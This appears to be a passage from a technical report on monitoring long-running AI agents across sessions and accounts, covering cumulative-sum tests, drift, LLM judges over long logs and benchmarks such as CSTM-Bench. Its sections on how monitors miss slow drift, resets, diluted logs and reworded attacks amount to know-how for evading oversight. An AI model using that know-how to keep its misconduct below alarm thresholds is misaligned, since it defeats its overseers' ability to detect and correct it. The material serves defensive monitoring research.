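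Corll's formula measures persistence as the share of messages that look suspicious, which suits a conversation of a few turns. In a run that lasts months, four suspicious messages among 400 would add almost nothing to the score, so the assistant's ordinary work would hide them.

A monitor that adds up scores has to decide how to treat old ones:

| Method | What it stores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
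| Fixed window, such as a calendar month | One total | Activity split between two windows |
| Sliding window of the last n sessions | n scores | A steady score below h/n |
| Exponential decay with factor d | One total | A steady score below h(1 − d) |
| Lifetime total | One total | Nothing in the end, but it also flags harmless users |
| Cumulative sum test | One total | A steady score below k |

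A fixed window has the same weakness as R2 under resets, because the allowance starts over with each new window. A sliding window doesn't reset, but a score loses all its influence at once when it leaves the window.

With exponential decay, the monitor multiplies its total by d before adding each new score. If every session scores r, the total T stops changing when T = dT + r, so it settles at r/(1 − d). The next table shows where it settles and the highest steady score that doesn't trigger an alarm set at 5.

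| d | Sessions until a score loses half its weight | Total at a steady 0.1 | Total at a steady 0.4 | Steady score tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 40 | 0.05 |

With d at 0.90, the total never reaches 5 even if the assistant scores 0.4 forever. With d at 0.99, ordinary work raises an alarm. The middle setting works for this office, because the total would rise from its normal level of 2 to 5 about 14 sessions after the change. Scores vary in practice, so a total that settles just below the alarm level will sometimes cross it by chance. An attacker who knows d and the alarm level can work out roughly how much misconduct the monitor tolerates.

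A lifetime total eventually catches any steady misconduct, but it also flags harmless customers. Suppose the firm also scores each customer's messages for attempts to manipulate the assistant. A harmless customer whose messages average 0.02, because of an odd phrase now and then, reaches a total of 5 after 250 messages. Every regular customer eventually triggers an alarm, because the total mostly measures how long someone has been a customer.

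Subtracting k from every score prevents this only if the sum can't go below zero. Otherwise, 300 normal sessions would take the assistant's sum to −30. After the change to an average of 0.4, it would take 150 sessions to get back to zero and another 25 to reach the alarm level. Someone could deliberately lower the sum this way. Two of the counter designs that Zhou and colleagues studied have no lower limit. When an answer's reliability falls from 95% to 75%, the chance that the counter never rejects it is at least 50% in one design and 89% in the other.

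All these methods require deciding whose scores belong together. If someone spreads an attack over several accounts, the monitor has to group the sessions before it adds up their scores.

### False alarms without episodes

A firm can measure the share of harmless episodes that a monitor flags when an agent works in episodes, but an agent that runs indefinitely has only one episode, and almost any monitor will flag it eventually. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless actions. An agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day will trigger about one false alarm a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% on the first day and 99.9% by the end of the first week.

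Repeating an ordinary statistical test causes the same problem. A test at the 5% level, used once, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) repeated such a test on a sliding window whenever a new observation arrived, and the test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

Statisticians therefore use the average run length, the average number of observations before the first false alarm when nothing has changed. The textbook chapter compares testing each observation separately with the cumulative sum test. Shifts are in standard deviations, and the other columns give the average number of observations until an alarm.

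| Shift | Single observations | Cumulative sum | Cumulative sum starting at h/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The cumulative sum test detects a small shift about four times as fast as looking at single observations, and it raises fewer false alarms. Looking at single observations is slightly faster for large shifts, so engineers often run both, according to the chapter. The figures assume normally distributed observations with a known average and spread, and suspicion scores may not fit these assumptions.

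The last column shows a version for restarting a machine after a repair that may not have worked. S starts at half the alarm level instead of zero, which speeds up detection if the fault is still there. The office could do the same when its monitor loses S in a crash. This wouldn't be enough for a monitor that is cleared every night, because one session can't raise S from 2.5 to 5.

To know how often to expect false alarms, the firm has to convert the average run length into time. With an average run length of 465 observations, a monitor that scores one session a day raises a false alarm about every 15 months, but one that scores 1,000 actions a day raises about two a day. False alarms also add up across agents, so a company that runs 200 assistants, each with its own daily score, would get one every two or three days.

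Making false alarms rarer slows detection only a little if k is right. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, with the +7 and −1 weights, detection takes 41 uses at one false alarm per 160,000 uses, and 54 uses at one per 3 million. With equal weights, detection takes 5.7 times as long at the first rate and 13 times as long at the second.

### Tests valid at any stopping time

The textbook run lengths assume that scores during normal operation are independent and identically distributed. An assistant's scores are neither, since one difficult customer can affect a whole week of them. Shin and colleagues developed e-detectors, which guarantee a minimum average run length without either assumption.

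An e-detector works like a series of bets against normal behaviour. Before each session the monitor stakes a new dollar, along with everything it has won so far. The session's score then multiplies the whole amount by a factor L, chosen so that its expected value is at most 1 while behaviour is normal. If M is the monitor's fortune, the update is:

`M becomes L × (M + 1)`

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which is $1,000 for α = 0.001. While behaviour is normal, the bets don't make money on average, so the expected fortune is at most the number of dollars staked, which is one per session. A false alarm therefore takes at least 1,000 sessions on average. This holds even if each score depends on earlier ones.

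Suppose normal sessions in the office score at most 0.1 on average, whatever has happened before. The monitor could use L = 1 + 2(x − 0.1). If every session scored exactly 0.1, L would always be 1 and M would reach 1,000 at session 1,000. If every session scored 0.4, L would be 1.6 and M would pass 1,000 at session 13. M would take somewhat longer if the scores varied around 0.4. If the monitor were cleared every night, M would never exceed 2.8.

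Some tests offer a stricter guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* defines a valid monitor as one whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long it runs. Shin and colleagues explain that such a monitor takes longer to detect later changes, with a delay that typically grows with the logarithm of the time already elapsed. For an assistant that works for years, a limit on the average run length is usually more practical, because staff can investigate an occasional false alarm. The stricter guarantee makes sense for a deployment with a planned end, or when an alarm shuts the agent down permanently.

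Either kind of test lets the firm check the result at any time. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes an alarm of the stricter kind that a program can check after any tool call or batch of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested continuous monitoring against attackers who knew the alarm rule and could see the monitor's current total. Over 48 deployments, monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run. The monitor raised no alarm in 48 control runs without an active attack. The remaining violations happen while the monitor is gathering evidence, so a firm should still use exact rules to block actions that would be unacceptable even once.

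### When normal behaviour drifts

Every method so far compares the assistant with a fixed idea of normal, but normal behavior can change over months. Possible causes, according to Xie, are model updates, new users, and changes in tools and retrieved documents. If the firm takes on a supplier that legitimately needs more customer details, for example, the average score might rise from 0.1 to 0.25. With k at 0.2, the cumulative sum test would then raise an alarm about every 100 sessions, restarting after each one.

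Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem in a simulated group of five agents that learn by asking each other questions. The correct answers to some questions change over time, so the agents have to keep learning. They summarised the group's behaviour in one number and tracked it with two control charts, which raise an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range. The chart with a fixed range repeatedly flagged ordinary learning. The other recalculated its range from the last 200 steps and mostly avoided these false alarms.

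They then made one agent start giving a planted answer, up to 75% of the time. The adaptive chart detected the change when it happened over 10 steps, but when it took 800 steps, the chart's range shifted with the behaviour and the chart raised few alarms. The slow attack also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

Helm and colleagues prove that an adaptive chart cannot detect a sudden, lasting shift once its whole window lies after the shift. A cumulative sum test with a recalculated baseline has the same weakness, because it keeps only the evidence it gathered while the shift was entering the window. An attacker can prevent the test from gathering even that evidence by keeping each step's deviation below k.

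A moving baseline therefore works like a gradual reset, even if the monitor never clears S. Suppose the assistant's average score starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.02 every month. If the firm sets k each month to the previous month's average plus 0.1, each month's average is 0.08 below k. The monitor never raises an alarm, even though the average reaches 0.34 after a year. With k fixed at 0.2, it raises an alarm in the tenth month.

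Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every slow attacker. They haven't proved this, and their simulation was small. For the 100 repeated runs of each attack, they replaced the language model with a simpler program. But any monitor that learns what is normal only from the agent's recent behaviour does face this difficulty, because a slow attack and a slow, legitimate change can produce the same scores.

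The firm knows, independently of those scores, when it has taken on a supplier or installed a new model, so it can have a person approve a new k then and leave k alone otherwise. It can also run a second test with the original k and a high alarm level, so that someone occasionally reviews the total change since the beginning.

The scores may also drift because the model that produces them has changed. To detect this, Li has the scoring model re-score a fixed set of human-labelled examples at regular intervals. Nothing the monitored system does can affect these examples, so if their scores move, the scoring model has changed. When Li switched the scoring model to another version, this method correctly identified the scoring model as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave it a stricter scoring prompt, which also disturbed the main monitor, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs. The office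 could set aside a few hundred labelled sessions and store them where the assistant can't change them.

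## Using a language model to judge a long history

The suspicion scores that a monitor adds up often come from a language model, or judge, that reads one session at a time. Adding them up doesn't help if no single session looks suspicious. Suppose the office assistant copies customer addresses into a note on Monday, turns the note into "meeting material" on Wednesday and emails that file to a supplier on Friday. Each session looks like ordinary work and scores close to zero, but together they leak the addresses to an outsider. To detect this, the judge needs information from more than one session.

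### Four inputs for the judge

The firm can show the judge the current session, the whole log, a running summary, or a small buffer of selected past events. The table below compares how many tokens the judge reads under each option for an assistant that has worked for 300 sessions, with ten events per session and 200 tokens per event. The judge checks every event as it arrives. The summary is 1,000 tokens long, and the buffer holds 50 events.

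| Input | Tokens read to check event 3,000 | What the judge can't see | When the verdict arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current session | Up to 2,000 | Anything from earlier sessions | Immediately, but only for harm visible within the session |
| Whole log | 600,000 | Nothing, until the log outgrows the context window | Immediately if the judge rereads the log at every event, otherwise at the next scheduled check |
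| Running summary | 1,200, plus up to 1,000 written | Details that the summary left out | Immediately if the model updates the summary at every event |
| Buffer | 10,200 | Events that looked ordinary when they arrived | Immediately |

Rereading the whole log at every event would take about 900 million tokens by event 3,000, so a firm would probably run this judge only once a day or once a week, and Friday's email could be gone before the next check. AI suppliers can reduce the cost by caching, which reuses computation from the last call for the input before the first difference. Caching works well for a log because new events are added only at the end.

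Each of the shorter inputs can miss the leak. A judge that reads only Friday's session sees an attachment with a harmless-looking name. A summary might mention "meeting material" but not the addresses in it. A buffer might never store Monday's event, because copying addresses is a normal part of the job.

### Sequential monitors

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) took an early step beyond judging single messages. They designed lightweight sequential monitors for decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. After each new message, the monitor reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability that the requests serve a harmful goal.

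In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) reran the 2025 prompts on synthetic agent conversations. They also tested prompt injection, in which a tool result contains an attacker's instructions. The table gives the AUC for the judge, the open-weight model Gemma 4. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

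| What the judge rates | Decomposition | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user and tools (a 2025 prompt) | 0.945 | 0.511 |
| The agent's action (the same prompt, adapted) | 0.911 | 0.852 |
| The agent's action (a new prompt, with the full history) | 0.952 | 0.985 |

The 2025 prompt did no better than chance on injections because the harmless conversations contained the same planted instructions. The only difference was that the agent refused to follow them in the harmless conversations, so a judge had to look at what the agent did.

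Judges also tended to flag conversations too early. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent's first harmful step but before the harmful task was complete. With false positives limited to 10% of harmless conversations, most judges flagged 78% to 96% of decomposition attacks, but the first flag was well timed in only 14% to 50% of attacks. Nearly all the badly timed flags came before the agent had done anything harmful. Such a flag was a false alarm if the agent then refused the harmful request. On most of the models tested, judges that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

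### How long inputs hide evidence

A sequential monitor rereads a growing history, which works for a conversation but becomes less reliable as the history gets longer. Martin and Roger measured this in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026) with recordings of coding agents, some of which disabled a firewall. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity were added before the recordings, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as without the addition.

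Detection was worst when the dangerous action was in the middle. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the recording and 100,000 after it, a judge that answered without extended reasoning detected only 5% of the attacks. Extended reasoning made Opus 4.6 much more resistant. Newer models may do better, but a firm can find out only by testing its judge on logs as long as the firm's own.

Repeated checks during the run also helped, because some of them came while the dangerous action was still recent. Reminders to look for harmful actions, placed after each tool call, helped with obvious attacks but not subtle ones. Each of these attacks took up a short part of the log. Martin and Roger expect that an attack spread over the whole log, like the leak of the customer list, could be even harder to detect.

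Length can also make harmless work look suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened recordings of an agent handling a bank transfer. Above 30,000 tokens, standard judges gave harmless recordings higher suspicion scores than harmful ones, so changing the alarm threshold wouldn't separate them.

Results on short sessions don't show which judges will have trouble with long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested sessions of 2 to 64 turns and reported that two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did little better than chance on long ones.

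Irrelevant history may be a problem even in short runs. In *StepShield* (2026), where runs had at most 20 steps, a judge detected 58% of violations from the current step alone, 62% when it also received the previous five steps, and 60% when it received all previous steps, though these differences are small. A five-step window would also miss the leak in the office, because by Friday it would no longer include Monday's note.

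### CSTM-Bench: three inputs compared

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three of the four inputs on attacks that extend over many sessions. The benchmark, CSTM-Bench, came out in April 2026 and contains 54 synthetic scenarios: 26 attacks, 14 cases of ordinary harmless work and 14 hard harmless cases that resemble attacks. In some hard cases, a user makes a long series of harmless approvals and then asks for one more. In others, several agents each receive part of a harmless instruction.

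Each scenario includes a written policy for the agent, which determines what counts as a violation. For example, a customer-support agent must never share credentials. An attack scenario has 22 to 40 messages, almost all in separate sessions, and on average about four of these messages belong to the attack.

The benchmark has two versions. The second keeps the same harmless scenarios but rewords the attacks so that the harm is less visible within single sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout.

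| Judge's input | Attacks detected, original | Attacks detected, reworded | Ordinary harmless cases flagged | Hard harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| 50-entry buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The per-session judge's perfect score on the original attacks is less impressive because it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. It flags a scenario if it flags any of the scenario's sessions. The harmless scenarios average roughly 17 sessions, so a false alarm on 1.4% of sessions would be enough to flag 21% of them.

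### Why the full log failed although it fitted

The longest log took up only 15% of the judge's context window, so the judge received every message. Azarafrooz attributes the missed attacks to dilution. The judge had to give one verdict on a log of mostly routine work, and a few suspicious messages were not enough to change that verdict.

The best evidence for this comes from comparing the two judges that read the original messages. On the reworded attacks, the judge that read the full log missed six scenarios in which the same model, reading one session at a time, flagged at least one session. Some of those flags may have been lucky, because a scenario counts as detected even if the flagged session was harmless.

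The per-session judge also found nothing in the other seven scenarios that the full-log judge missed, so dilution doesn't explain all the misses. The rewording may have hidden the harm from both judges.

The full log did contain some evidence missing from single sessions. The per-session judge missed 12 reworded attacks, and the full-log judge detected five of them, including a chain of steps to collect login details. Together, the two judges detected 19 of the 26 attacks, the same number as the buffer alone, but running both would also produce the false alarms of both.

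### How the buffer chose its entries, and what it missed

The buffer uses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Before the run, a program generates examples of messages that comply with the agent's policy and measures how far each one is from their average. During the run, the program stores a message only if it is further from that average than about 90% of the examples. If the buffer exceeds 50 entries, the program merges similar ones and shows the judge only the text of the entry with the greater weight, which is initially the more unusual message. The judge receives the entries in order of weight rather than time.

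On the original attacks, the buffer missed only a scenario in which several agents coordinate without an explicit agreement. After the rewording, it missed that one and six more:

| Attack the buffer missed after rewording | Detected by another judge? |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in images | No |
| An attacker who switches identity between sessions | Yes, with the full log |
| Gradual weakening of the agent's instructions | No |
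| An attack through a coding assistant | Yes, one session at a time |
| Financial exploitation | No |
| Harmful work passed through sub-agents | No |

Azarafrooz explains that in the identity-switching case, the reworded messages no longer looked unusual enough to rank highly. Any buffer that selects events as they arrive has this basic weakness, because an event's importance may become clear only later. The buffer did detect two reworded attacks that both other judges missed, one that moved between applications and one that planted false information in stored memory.

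CSTM-Bench doesn't test what happens when the buffer is full. No attack scenario has more than 40 messages, so a 50-entry buffer never had to merge anything. Filtering and reordering the messages may help a judge, but the results don't show that 50 entries are enough for months of work.

In the office, the buffer would eventually fill up, and merging could cause serious errors. If Dana and Ed both write "please stop emailing me", the program would merge their nearly identical messages, and the judge would see only one. An ordinary opt-out might not enter the buffer at all, because customers are allowed to send one, so the monitor for R3 still needs its exact list.

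Some of the buffer's advantage may also come from its prompt, which differed from the full-log judge's. Each judge gave one verdict per scenario, so the experiment doesn't show how early either would raise an alarm on a live agent. The buffer's cost advantage is also uncertain, because caching can reuse only the entries before the first change, and on average these made up only 44% of the buffer from one check to the next.

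With only 26 attacks, the differences could partly be chance. The buffer and the full log gave different results on eight reworded attacks, and the buffer detected seven of those. If the two inputs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. All the judges used one Anthropic model, and Azarafrooz did not try to optimise the judges' prompts. Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, which publishes a plug-in with a similar buffer, and the paper came out without the experiment code. An independent test with other models and longer histories would be more convincing.

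### Summaries that keep the right details

CSTM-Bench doesn't include a running summary, but Anthropic had already used a related design to look for misuse of its models. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens and a second step summarises hundreds of these summaries, usually for one user. This can reveal a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with large numbers of clicks, even though each click looks like a harmless website test. The final report cites individual interactions so that a person can check them.

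Human reviewers rated 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues say the quality of the combined summaries is harder to measure. A small omission can also matter more over several sessions than within one. For example, "Created meeting material" adequately summarizes Wednesday's session unless the judge needs to know which note the assistant used.

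Another approach is to record specific warning signs instead of a general summary. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks how far a conversation has drifted, what information has come out and whether the model's refusals are weakening. This takes little space, but a judge that receives only these measures can't check for problems they don't cover.

A ledger is a more flexible record. One model writes down what the agent did, without giving an opinion, and another judges the ledger. In *Paranoid Monitors*, this separation led judges to score harmful recordings more than 1.5 points higher on average than harmless ones in inputs of over 50,000 tokens, while standard judges scored the two almost the same.

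Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, had a model write ledgers without telling it which rules the judge would later check. This would let the firm apply a new rule to old sessions without rereading them. On one set of long recordings, checking a ledger took about 2,100 tokens, compared with 30,000 for the full recording. Writing the ledger also uses tokens, so the method saves tokens only when there are two or more separate checks. For eight checks, the total was 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without one.

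The ledger also improved accuracy on rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hasn't mentioned:

| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full recording, same judge | 0.706 |
| Full recording, larger judge | 0.713 |
| Ledger | 0.777 |
| Ledger plus the full action log | 0.691 |

Adding the full log gave the judge more evidence but made it less accurate, which fits the dilution that Azarafrooz describes. But the effect depends on the task. When agents operated a computer and the evidence was in long files and command outputs, the full recording scored 0.896 and the ledger 0.770. Ledgers also did worse on rules about the content of messages, and some failed to record whether the user or the agent had taken an action.

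The ledger's format also matters. A chronological account kept the recipient, amount or file together with its action in 71% of cases, compared with 30% when the same model filled in a form with fixed headings. In one example, the form reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost an amount needed to apply a spending rule.

A useful ledger of the office leak would record that the assistant copied customer addresses into note 17 on Monday, made file 22 from note 17 on Wednesday and sent file 22 to a supplier on Friday. The judge could then follow the note and file numbers from one session to the next. Software could record these links, as in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), where a deterministic program organises the evidence with links to its sources and a language model only judges it.

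The firm should still keep the original log, because any fact left out of the ledger will be missing from every later check. Nagarajan and colleagues tested separate recordings rather than months of connected sessions, and did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger.

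## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

A ledger of one assistant's work doesn't include what happened in other accounts. Someone can spread harm over many sessions and accounts so that no single one shows it. To detect this, a monitor first has to work out which sessions belong together. CSTM-Bench skipped that step by giving its judges sessions already sorted into scenarios.

### The 2025 espionage case

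Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into computer systems. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, in tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

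The attackers' software kept track of the operation across sessions, so a monitor that reset with each session would have had less information about the attack's history than the attackers had. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) that Anthropic identified the misuse by "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions". Anthropic is less specific in its own report, attributing the first alarm to the sustained nature of the attack. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them.

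Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of operating has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### How the online stateful monitor works

Brown and colleagues published their monitor in May 2026. It links related requests while the agents are still working. Its state key is a cluster of similar requests, rather than a session or an account. For each new request, it follows these steps:

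1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model, like the one behind CSTM-Bench's buffer, turns the conversation into a list of numbers.
3. The program compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster, which is roughly the average of the conversations in it. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the program adjusts the centre. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
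4. The program stores the conversation and its score in the cluster's buffer, leaving out duplicates.
5. If the request's own score is high, or the cluster's evidence passes a threshold, a second judge reads the request together with the most suspicious stored conversations. The judge then allows or refuses the request.

The cluster's evidence is the sum of its k highest scores, and at least k stored conversations must also score above a minimum. In the example below, k is 3, the minimum is 0.4 and the threshold for the sum is 1.5. Each request comes from a different account.

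| Account | Score | Three highest scores so far | Sum | Second judge called? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9 | No |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.1 | No |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.4 | No |
| E | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.6 | Yes |

If the monitor kept a separate total for each account, no total would exceed 0.6. If it cleared its clusters every night and the requests arrived on five different days, it would never call the second judge either. Thousands of requests with very low scores would add up to an alarm in a lifetime total, but they can't here because only the k highest scores count.

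The second judge receives each stored conversation with its session identifier. It is instructed to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities.

### Why the monitor compares requests with cluster centres

One of the test streams contained 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. Comparing every pair would take about 377 million comparisons, and doubling the traffic would quadruple that number. A monitor that repeated all these comparisons for every new request would be far too slow to stop anything. Comparing only the new request with each earlier conversation would take about 27,000 comparisons, but that number would grow with every conversation.

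If the same traffic formed 500 clusters, the program would need only 500 comparisons per request, however many conversations each cluster contained. New kinds of activity still add clusters, and in the tests the monitor's memory use rose in proportion to the number of clusters.

The office in the running example wouldn't need this shortcut, because 300 sessions make only 44,850 pairs. But the office can't detect a campaign that also runs through other firms' assistants. The AI supplier may be able to, if its contracts let it keep the necessary records.

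### Results

The test campaigns were attempts at security-competition exercises, which the researchers treated as forbidden. They mixed these campaigns into recordings of ordinary coding and web tasks. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
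|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With looser settings in the heavier traffic, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns at a false positive rate of 4.30%. The standard monitor caught as many only at a false positive rate of 9.01%.

At those looser settings, Brown and colleagues report a detection delay of 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. They count a missed campaign's full length as its delay, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

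With the extra checks, response times stayed close to the standard monitor's for about 99% of requests, because the program rarely called the second judge.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The more related activity the monitor had stored from other sessions, the more often it flagged their harmful requests. A longer history within the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens. The monitor also caught people who repeatedly tried variants of the same jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards), even when they switched accounts.

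### Why the advantage narrows

Brown and colleagues say that the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table can't show by how much, because the two traffic levels have different false positive rates.

A likely reason is that large clusters contain many harmless requests that look suspicious by chance. Suppose one harmless request in 1,000 scores above the minimum and an alarm requires three such requests. A cluster of 300 harmless requests has a 0.4% chance of containing at least three, while a cluster of 3,000 has a 58% chance. The developer can raise the threshold, which lets small campaigns through, or call the second judge more often and show it more irrelevant conversations.

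Harmless requests build up in a cluster over time, just as they do with more traffic. A cluster that receives 300 a month will contain 3,000 after ten months if none are removed. An early sign of this problem appeared in the attack exercise, where ambiguous conversations stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false alarms. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and showing the second judge only the most suspicious entries. The published algorithm has no step that expires old entries, but a monitor that runs for years would need one. Unlike an approval under R1, a suspicion has no later event that naturally ends it, so the provider would have to choose a time limit.

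### What the false positive rate means in practice

A false positive rate of 1.47% on 27,200 harmless conversations produces about 400 false flags. The same stream contained 272 harmful conversations, so even if the monitor had flagged all of them, only 40% of its flags would have been correct. The actual share was probably lower, because a campaign can count as caught after a single refusal.

Harmful conversations are likely to be much rarer in real traffic. If there were one for every 10,000 harmless conversations, the same false-positive rate would produce 147 false flags for every harmful conversation.

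A second judge can reduce such errors. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage of a two-stage system can tolerate more false positives, because the exchanges it flags go to a more accurate model instead of being refused. But the system in Brown and colleagues' test already had a second judge, and the 400 false flags are conversations in which it still refused a request.

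The errors also probably affect some users more than others. Someone who tests a company's defences for a living will keep sending requests that resemble an attack, and the monitor will keep matching them to the same clusters. According to the second judge's instructions, the test policy can block legitimate security work. The harmless traffic consisted mainly of ordinary tasks, so the measured error rate may be too low for security testers.

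### Other ways to link sessions

Some researchers have tried to link sessions by how people and programs behave as well as by what they ask for. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, consider a company whose teams run separate agents behind one shared gateway. Their program compares sessions by their sequences of tool calls and the writing style of their prompts. It distinguished same-campaign pairs of sessions from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.82, compared with at most 0.52 for linking sessions by their scores from ordinary detectors. Language-model judges reached at most 0.51, but they received the sessions in batches of 50 and couldn't compare sessions in different batches.

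An AUC of 0.82 can still produce mostly false matches when true matches are rare. The test's 2,000 sessions formed almost two million pairs, of which only 1,728 came from the same campaign. Of the 20 highest-scoring pairs, two were correct. This is over 100 times better than choosing pairs at random, but banning accounts on this basis would be a mistake for the other 18 pairs. Park and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to decide which cases analysts examine first, not to enforce rules automatically.

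In another test, one attacker wrote in different styles and unrelated attackers shared a style. Linking by style alone gave an AUC of 0.27, far worse than chance, because it grouped unrelated attackers who wrote alike. Linking by tool-call patterns still gave 0.69.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests monitors for distillation campaigns, in which groups of accounts collect a model's answers to train a competing model. The tests added simulated campaigns to real chat logs. A monitor that compared whole groups of accounts caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of harmless samples, while monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none. However, the campaigns in these tests made up at least 14% of the accounts sampled. Khilar found no reliable detector for campaigns that made up 2.5%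 or less, and a campaign's share of a real provider's accounts could be far smaller.

The group monitor reacted just as strongly to a harmless team running a standard test of the model from ten accounts. Khilar proves that some confusion of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks. A monitor with a false alarm rate of at most α can then detect the campaign with probability at most α/π. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can detect the campaign at most 5% of the time. A better algorithm can't raise this limit, so the provider needs another kind of evidence.

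One possible way to link accounts is by the timing of their requests. Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a method that starts with accounts flagged by another detector and ranks all the others by how closely their timing is connected to that of the flagged accounts. When the flagged accounts made up 20% of a group, the AUC for finding the rest was 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. At an AUC of 0.92, an average of 240 out of 3,000 unrelated accounts would still rank above a given member of the group.

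Timing was much less useful in Park and colleagues' tests, where it gave an AUC of 0.56 by itself. Their sessions contained a few tool calls each, whereas Khilar's groups sent a steady stream of requests through shared software.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, start with an agent that somebody has observed and search the AI supplier's logs for the account behind it. *BinaryShield* (2025) lets separate services share fingerprints of suspicious prompts without sharing the prompts themselves, which could help them notice when they face the same attack.

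Providers can also link accounts using stronger evidence than similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company connected about 24,000 accounts to three campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

### People grouped with strangers

Every kind of evidence that links members of a campaign can also link people who have done nothing wrong:

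| Evidence | Harmless people it may group together |
|---|---|
| Similar requests | Students working on the same homework |
| Writing style and tool use | Colleagues who follow the same working habits |
| Request timing | Employees of a company that spreads its work over several accounts |
| Shared infrastructure | Customers of the same reseller |

Suppose the office announces that it is moving, and 50 customers ask the assistant in the same week which address it has on file for them. Their messages will fall into one cluster. If two or three of those messages look slightly suspicious, the monitor may refuse a request from a customer whose own messages are ordinary.

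Expanding a group from a few flagged accounts can spread a wrong flag to other accounts. Khilar included a legitimate company in the timing tests, and the method linked its accounts as successfully as it linked those of a campaign. Khilar notes that timing shows that accounts share machinery, but "not why" they share it. If a provider wrongly flags one of the company's accounts, the method will lead the provider to the others.

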